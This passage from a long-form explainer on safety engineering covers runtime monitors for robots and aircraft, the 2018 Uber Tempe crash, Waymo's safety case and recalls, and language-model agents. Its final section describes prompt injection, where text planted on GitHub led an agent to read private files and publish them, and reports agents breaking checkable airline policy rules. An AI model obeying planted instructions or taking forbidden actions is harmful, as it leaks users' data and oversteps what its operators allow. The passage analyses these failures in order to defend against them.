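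- Its sensors report the danger correctly and early enough.
- It takes over while the system is still recoverable, after allowing for every delay.
- The backup can bring the system into a state that is safe and will stay safe.
- The monitor and the backup run correctly, and the main controller cannot block their commands.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all the parts run on one computer and it freezes, the backup freezes too.

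Process plants use a similar division of labour. A safety instrumented function monitors for a dangerous condition and responds with a specific action. In a chemical reactor, for example, it might close the feed valve when the pressure gets too high, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. Benjumea and colleagues built their agent to serve as this kind of function for a robot.

### From a hazard to a formula

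The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner. It estimates its position and plans its path with standard packages for ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used framework that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. Sensor noise or a wrong position estimate can lead the robot into an obstacle.

Benjumea had previously analysed the hazards of using a robot for routine inspections at a British nuclear site. One of the resulting requirements was that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. The team refined this to say that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Safe-ROS implements this one requirement.

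The next step was to write it in FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), which translates structured English into temporal logic. A FRET requirement has fields for when it applies, what triggers it, which component is responsible, how quickly the component must respond and what the response is. In this format, the requirement reads:

`(global) whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped`

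"Global" means that it applies in every mode of operation. FRET turned the sentence into

G (too_close → F stopped)

or "always, if the robot is too close, then eventually it has stopped." Like the morphine pump's formula, this sets no deadline. The English requirement said "immediately", and FRET can express deadlines. The team used "eventually" because AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, cannot handle explicit timing.

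### A program with one plan

A Java program reads the laser scans and finds the shortest distance in each. If that is less than 0.05 metres, the Java program gives the agent the belief "too close". The agent's only plan is:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+too_close: {True}` | Trigger: the agent has just acquired the belief that it is too close, with no further conditions |
| `stop_moving` | Step: send the stop signal |
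| `+stopped` | Step: add the belief that the robot has stopped |

AJPF verified that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This is a weak result because the agent adds the second belief itself, without any reading from the wheels. The formula would still hold if the agent added the belief without sending the stop signal. AJPF can also check actions, as it did for lane changes in the platoon, so a formula requiring the agent to send the stop signal would have been a better test.

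The check may have been weaker still. For the verification, the team replaced the laser data with a small program that supplies random beliefs. The published excerpt of this program supplies only "stopped", never "too close". If the complete program does the same, the situation the requirement covers never arose, so the formula was trivially true. The oracle for Deep Space 1's planner listed such cases separately.

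The verification also did not cover the step from laser data to belief. A scanner measures distance from itself, not from the edge of the robot. If it sits 20 centimetres behind the front bumper, an obstacle 5 centimetres from the bumper produces a reading of 25 centimetres, and a 5-centimetre threshold would never trigger in time. The published excerpt contains no correction for this offset, though another part of the program may.

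### Proving the link to the wheels

The team put a small program, the orchestrator, between the navigation software and the motors so that a stop signal would work even if the navigation software failed to act on it. The orchestrator normally passes on every speed command unchanged. After a stop signal, it replaces the commands with zero speed.

They verified the orchestrator's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. In Dafny, a programmer states what must be true when each procedure finishes, and the prover tries to show that it is true for every possible input. The orchestrator has three procedures:

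1. At the start, no stop is in force.
2. When a signal arrives from the safety agent, the orchestrator records whether it is a request to stop.
3. When a speed command arrives, the output is zero if a stop is in force and the original command otherwise.

Dafny proved all three automatically. Together they establish that no navigation command can get through while a stop is in force, however faulty the navigation software is. This is more useful than the AJPF result because it concerns what the orchestrator sends to the motors rather than what the agent believes.

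The real orchestrator is written in Python, and the team modelled it in Dafny by hand, so the two may differ. In the model, a stop signal has no effect until the next speed command arrives, so if the navigation software froze and sent no more commands, the model would never set the speed to zero. The model also keeps the stop in force until a signal cancels it, whereas Benjumea and colleagues describe the real robot as moving again once it no longer receives stop signals. The proof therefore doesn't establish when the real robot may start moving again.

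### Simulation and laboratory tests

In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The safety agent stopped it so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths away from unsafe areas. The agent still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the team placed cones and barrels in the robot's way, moved some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold distance.

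These tests covered things the proofs left out, including the real scanner and the delays between programs. But they do not provide a failure rate, and the team describes the work as a proof of concept.

The safety agent and the navigation software also shared one scanner and one computer. If the scanner missed a glass panel, the navigation software could steer towards it and the safety agent would not intervene. The morphine pump's limiter has its own flow sensor, which avoids this shared failure. Benjumea and colleagues want to give the safety system separate processors and redundant sensors in a final version. They note that nobody verified the ROS message-passing software and that the operating system was not certified for safety.

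They concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. The case for an agent depends on what it might do later, such as guide the robot back to a door along stored waypoints.

### When 5 centimetres is too late

A robot keeps moving after its scanner detects an obstacle. Its total stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to complete a scan and another 0.1 seconds for the messages to pass through the agent and the orchestrator, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. These values are invented but plausible for a small robot.

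| Speed (m/s) | Distance before braking (cm) | Braking distance (cm) | Total (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

At 0.2 metres per second, the robot stops just as it touches the obstacle. At 0.5 metres per second, it hits the obstacle at full speed before the brakes act. The formula that AJPF checked would hold in every row.

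The robot's stopping distance depends on both its speed and how long the computer takes to respond. If the shared computer is busy and takes 0.1 seconds longer, the robot moving at 0.2 metres per second needs 7 centimetres to stop and collides. The laboratory robot's success therefore doesn't show that a faster robot, or one with a slower computer, would be safe.

Engineers could limit the speed to 0.1 metres per second or make the stopping threshold grow with speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the threshold would be about 20 centimetres, with a small margin. In both cases, they would need to verify that the whole chain from scanner to brakes meets a deadline. Benjumea and colleagues suggest following the platoon study, which derived a timed model from the agent's program and checked it separately.

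No threshold is enough for every moving obstacle, because the robot's only safety action is to stop. If a forklift drives at the robot when it is already stationary, the robot can do nothing more to avoid a collision.

### When stopping is dangerous

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not guarantee safety. The rover that Luckcuck and colleagues use as an example patrols steel drums of radioactive waste and should avoid areas of high radiation if it can. If a monitor stopped it there, radiation could damage its electronics, and somebody might have to go in and fetch it. A backup that drove the rover out instead would no longer be simple, because it would need a route, a working position estimate and enough battery power.

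An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup controller needs a manoeuvre that it can continue safely, such as circling clear of obstacles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't have to verify this controller in advance. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the monitor simulates the backup's proposed path and accepts it only if the path ends in a known safe state. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last accepted one. Mehmood and colleagues applied the method to groups of simulated F-16s under neural-network control and proved that they would not collide, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

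Auto GCAS, which prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, has saved at least one pilot. In May 2016 a student lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions was only third among the system's main requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues list situations in which the recovery must not start, including landing and aerial refuelling. It must also stay off if a supporting component has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off leaves the pilot without protection, but is safer than a recovery based on false data.

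False alarms do harm as well. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers asked test pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts within the last 1.5 seconds in which it could still succeed.

Several monitors can also trigger incompatible actions. An aircraft near both the ground and restricted airspace might avoid the ground first and fly into the restricted area. An integrated monitor could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would be larger and harder to verify. For these reasons, Hobbs and colleagues advise against a runtime monitor when a simple controller can do the whole job.

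### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used the same pattern on a much larger scale. Its Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can run experimental control software. In Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the research agency DARPA, software pilots trained by machine learning flew the aircraft in dogfights.

The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights.

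The first 12 AI flight tests, some of them for a separate Air Force programme, took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that engineers could revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. Such quick revision is a major advantage of the pattern, because the evidence for the monitor remains valid when the controller changes.

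Air Combat Evolution made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. In the dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI.

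Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips intervened, so the figures don't show how safely the learned pilots would have flown without them. Twenty-one flights are also far too few to measure an accident rate. Even if none ended in an accident, the true rate could be as high as 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. The safety argument therefore depends on the trips and on the human who takes over. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup in place of that human.

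Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, continually simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

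The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When βh falls to 1, the backup's share is 37 percent, and at the limit it is 100 percent.

In five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of restricted airspace. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the g-force briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. For this limit, Guardrails only capped the command, and the aircraft overshot because its response was more complicated than in the simplified model. An extra margin would have prevented this, as it would for the inspection robot.

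Later tests gave machine-learned pilots more tasks. The Aviationist (February 2026) reported on missile-evasion agents that had trained for hours on billions of simulated missions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, and that the school tested enhanced safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which appears to describe the same infrared tests, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights against a real T-38 jet.

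## Automated cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and the safety cases that followed

Uber's test cars, like the X-62A, relied on a human to take over in an emergency. That safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. One car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop, with an operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second account from the car's recordings.

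The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added a laser scanner, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. The software reported no faults during the trip. The road was dry and had street lights, and nothing blocked the view of the woman. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

### The last six seconds

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

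| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
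| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its type. It usually assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. A few seconds of positions would have shown that the woman was walking from the car's left to its right, however the software classified her.

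At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to do this, and the software detected an emergency.

### What the one-second delay did

Uber's engineers worried that false detections would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. So if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity), or a very sudden increase in braking, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently.

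In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. By the time it began, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software would have immediately sounded the alarm and started slowing the car gently. The rule against braking hard merely to soften an impact mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the delay or that rule, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

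The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as a runtime monitor. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on prioritising the brake commands, so that both systems could run together.

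### The missing requirement

The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman the car hit as one.

This omission is separate from the decision to discard past positions. Requiring the software to expect pedestrians anywhere would not have helped when it mistook a person for a bicycle, whereas keeping past positions would have helped with any moving object. Uber later corrected both problems. In its simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

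Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. If Uber had traced each hazard to a requirement, it would have found that it relied almost entirely on the operator to handle this one.

A system with a gap like this can pass every test because engineers usually derive tests from requirements. If the requirements mention pedestrians only at crosswalks, the tests will too, and a coverage report can still show every requirement as tested. The platoon researchers used a driving simulator and discovered a similar gap in their model, which left out failed lane changes.

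Driving on real roads can reveal missing requirements, but only if the situation arises in a dangerous form and somebody records it as a software failure. If an alert operator brakes for a pedestrian, the trip ends safely and the software's failure may go unrecorded. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even 50,000 trips without a fatal collision would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one fatal collision in every 17,000 trips.

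Newer test suites include people crossing the road where there is no crosswalk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) lists 783 test cases for an automated driving program, and 33 of them involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossing this way.

### Supervision and company safety practice

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators therefore named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also cited Uber's poor safety practices, the drug-impaired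 pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Uber had reduced its protection against complacency in autumn 2017, when it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the videos, although in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

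Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Uber had practical reasons for removing the second operator, switching off Volvo's automatic braking and suppressing hard braking, but each decision made the car more dependent on one person's attention. A dedicated safety manager could have asked what would prevent a crash if that person looked away.

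### The operational design domain

A car's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

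The crash happened inside this domain, on a mapped 45 mph road in dry weather. Uber allowed the car to drive there at night, so the car needed to be able to handle whatever commonly happens on such a road, including people crossing between junctions. When a car can't handle a situation, engineers can improve the car or narrow the domain, and Uber did both. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit.

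### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic parts, such as a radar failure or a computer error that releases the brakes. The standard predates the Tempe crash but would not have been enough to prevent it, because the car had no such fault.

ISO 21448, whose full version appeared in 2022, covers cars that work as designed but have an inadequate design or specification. It distinguishes between known and unknown scenarios. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety arguments, follows this distinction, so developers have to argue both that the car handles the known scenarios and that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. The proposal also calls for monitoring after deployment, in case incidents show that the argument was wrong.

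Developers first choose a benchmark, such as the crash rate of human drivers. They use this to derive an acceptance criterion, the amount of risk that may remain, and then a validation target, the value a test must reach to show that the car meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several possible benchmarks. One is a positive risk balance, under which the new system must reduce risk overall. Another is the principle from medical software that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

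UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for autonomous products. The safety case must show that the product is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so the operational design domain is part of the claim. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate.

### Why road testing takes so many miles

Suppose the acceptance criterion is a fatality rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US average in 2013. If deaths occur at a constant rate, the earlier calculation for failures per hour also works for deaths per mile. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than r, a test must cover n miles without a death:

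n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Uber's 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop come to about 560,000 miles, or 0.2 percent of the original distance.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Developers change their software far more often than every 12 years, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count, so they can't establish a low fatality rate by road testing before they carry passengers. Less serious outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. At a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the same formula requires about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

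### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It first described its safety methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company turns these methods into a safety case, whose main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in a given context, so the definition sets no numerical limit.

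The argument covers hazards from the vehicle and its hardware, from its driving behaviour, and from running the service, including remote assistance and maintenance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each proposed release. For one, Waymo simulates conflicts caused by other road users and checks how well its software avoids collisions compared with a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the road. Another compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers. Others cover traffic rules, unnecessary stops, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and rare situations that could cause severe injuries.

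Waymo's staff have to judge the results as a whole because, according to Favarò and colleagues, it is not yet possible to combine all the risks into one figure. Favarò and colleagues publish the types of evidence but not the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see that Waymo sets a minimum score for obeying traffic rules, but cannot check whether it is strict enough.

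### 271 million miles

Waymo's strongest public evidence comes from after deployment. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group consists of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives these rates, which include crashes that were another driver's fault:

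| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that the benchmark predicts. The differences are much too large to be due to chance, so the main dispute is whether the benchmark is fair.

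Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises their injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The human injury rate is also much higher in San Francisco (6.71 per million miles) than in Phoenix (1.95), so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

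Critics also object that the human average is too easy to beat because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Waymo replies that these are the drivers on the road today, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims for its cars were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for recent models. The study's comparison with recent models deals with the objection about old cars, but the comparison with sober, attentive drivers still depends on simulations.

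Waymo employees carried out much of the research, but the methods have passed peer review and the crash reports are public. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded US research institute IIHS, notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and that other companies don't. Nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. In 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes and judged that a detached wheel, not the driving software, caused the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault.

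### School buses, floods and closed lanes

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses, and in one a student was still crossing the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

Waymo's cars had a rule to stop for school buses, but it conflicted with another rule. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was also supposed to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop for a bus, classify itself as obstructing the bus, and drive on. Testing each rule separately might miss this problem, which arises only when both apply.

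Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Its safety chief said the cars were now better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But in November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is running its own investigation.

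In May 2026 Waymo issued another recall, covering 3,791 vehicles, after an empty car slowed down for a flooded road in April but did not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports regulators' estimate that all of these vehicles had the defect. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, which had happened at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

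In November, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued another recall for closed lanes, with no remedy ready yet, and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The second recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

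The 2026 test suite that includes crossings without a crosswalk has no separate category for any of these situations. The freeway incidents also fall outside Waymo's crash comparison, which covers only surface streets. A crash rate also excludes cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even though the same behavior could injure a child another time. Waymo's low injury rate therefore doesn't contradict the regulators' concern.

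Investigators are also examining a Waymo car's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. Waymo says that even an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

### Rare, severe crashes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation above, but they do not establish a low fatality rate. The calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, not separately. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison, as Waymo acknowledges.

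That combined category is more informative. The published figures imply about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have 58. Allowing for chance in the Waymo count, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. For deaths alone, Waymo relies partly on simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulations are.

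In July 2026 Quartz reported that analysts had reservations about rare catastrophic crashes and about Waymo's cars driving only on mapped urban roads. The cars also share software, so one mistake can affect thousands of them at once, as the flooding recall showed. Crashes caused by such a mistake could come in clusters, so an average from past miles is a poor predictor of how bad the worst day could be. The average also combines many software releases. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. But the school bus recall applied only to software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that a single update introduced the problem.

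## Agents built on language models: written requirements and checks outside the model

Waymo's engineers put the rule about school buses into the cars' driving software. Companies that use agents built on large language models usually write their rules in ordinary English and rely on the model to follow them. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives. These agents answer customers, update medical records and write software. Their mistakes rarely kill anyone directly, but they can give away money, reveal a patient's illness or permanently delete records.

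### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces only text, so a surrounding program has to turn that text into actions. Developers give this program a set of tools, which are functions it can run. A shop's refund agent might have one tool that looks up an order and another that pays a refund. When a customer complains about a pair of headphones, the agent goes through this cycle:

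1. The program sends the model the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model replies with either a message to the customer or a tool call, a line of structured text such as `look_up_order(1182)`.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next message or tool call.

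In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that an agent's reliability depends above all on the program around the language model. In the main example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model suggests a cause and a remedy. The program checks the format of every tool call and tries the remedy in a simulation. It can then reduce the vehicle's power, but only with commands that operators can reverse.

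### Why instructions are not an enforceable specification

An airline might instruct its agent never to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. This rule is precise enough for an engineer to check afterwards, but it is only text that influences the model's output. If the model produces the cancellation anyway, the surrounding program runs it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in a widely used test of airline agents. With the full policy in the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52 percent of tasks, and the later GPT-5 did so in 20 percent. Newer models will probably do better, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that a model will never take a forbidden action.

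Instructions and data also reach the model as one text, so an outsider can plant instructions in the data, an attack known as prompt injection. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted text led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

Many instructions are also too vague to check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for the safety and security of agents. Sixty-one percent gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24 percent gave it only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. One benchmark for sales agents counted it as a privacy violation to answer whether a potential customer was "qualified" after "recent discussions", yet required an answer to an almost identical question.

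### Deciding what to delegate

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) want developers to write two documents before they build an agent. The first records why the task needs an agent. A task is a good candidate if nobody can specify its steps in advance, if it depends on unstructured text and several computer systems, and if people can check its progress and limit the harm. The team must also commit in advance to a measurable advantage the agent must have over a simpler solution.

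Arora and colleagues apply this to two invented projects. The first, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge, passes on condition that it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patients. The second, an agent that comments on programmers' code, fails because the steps are predictable and a single request to a language model would do nearly as well.

The second document sets out what the agent may do and when it must hand back control. Its central part sorts actions into three levels of authority:

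| Level | Authority | Hospital discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent acts without review | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists |
| Advisory | The agent proposes and a person approves | Flag discrepancies, draft discharge instructions |
| Prohibited | The agent never does it, whatever its instructions | Sign discharge orders, change standing medication orders |

The document also covers what the agent may remember, how it resolves conflicts, how the hospital monitors it, and what happens when something changes. The discharge agent must stop if chart data are still missing after two hours, and it must delete identifiable patient data when the case closes. A new version of the underlying model requires new tests of the boundaries between the levels.

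Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it on a real project. They would disqualify any agent whose actions are high-stakes, yet they accept the discharge agent, whose errors could send a patient home with the wrong drugs, because a clinician approves its drafts. Its safety therefore depends on clinicians continuing to read the drafts carefully after hundreds of good ones, which is similar to the vigilance Uber relied on in Tempe.

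Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, concentrate on the moment of handover. They want engineers to decide before deployment when an agent may continue, when it must become more cautious and when a person takes over. One of their examples is an agent that reminds an elderly person to take medicine. The program calculates an index of "regret", meaning the likelihood that another action would have been better:

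index = min(1, P × S / T), where P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

Here n is the number of recent reminders, S measures how slowly or unwillingly the person responds, and T is an estimate of their remaining trust, which starts at 1. Suppose S is about 1.58 because the person takes three times as long as expected to respond and has refused a few times. After two unanswered reminders, with T at 0.8, the index is 0.27 and the agent continues. After five, with T at 0.6, the index is 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.6 for more cautious behaviour. A human carer is brought in at a second, higher threshold.

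In 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor, the method prevented every silent failure, while a version that relied on surprising sensor readings failed in 96 percent of runs. The comparison favors the method because a frozen sensor produces no surprising readings, and because Almohammadi and colleagues counted failure as a collapse of T, a quantity in their own formula.

The researchers also applied the index to recorded runs of seven language models on the 208 harmful requests in AgentHarm. It raised the share of blocked requests from 84.1 to 90.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5 to 100 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, but made no difference for the other five. Both gains are optimistic because the researchers weighted each request by its known type of harm, which a program in real use would first have to identify. Fixing the handover thresholds in advance is sensible because people can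 then review them, but there is little evidence yet that this index is the right thing to measure.

### From a hazard to a limit on tool calls

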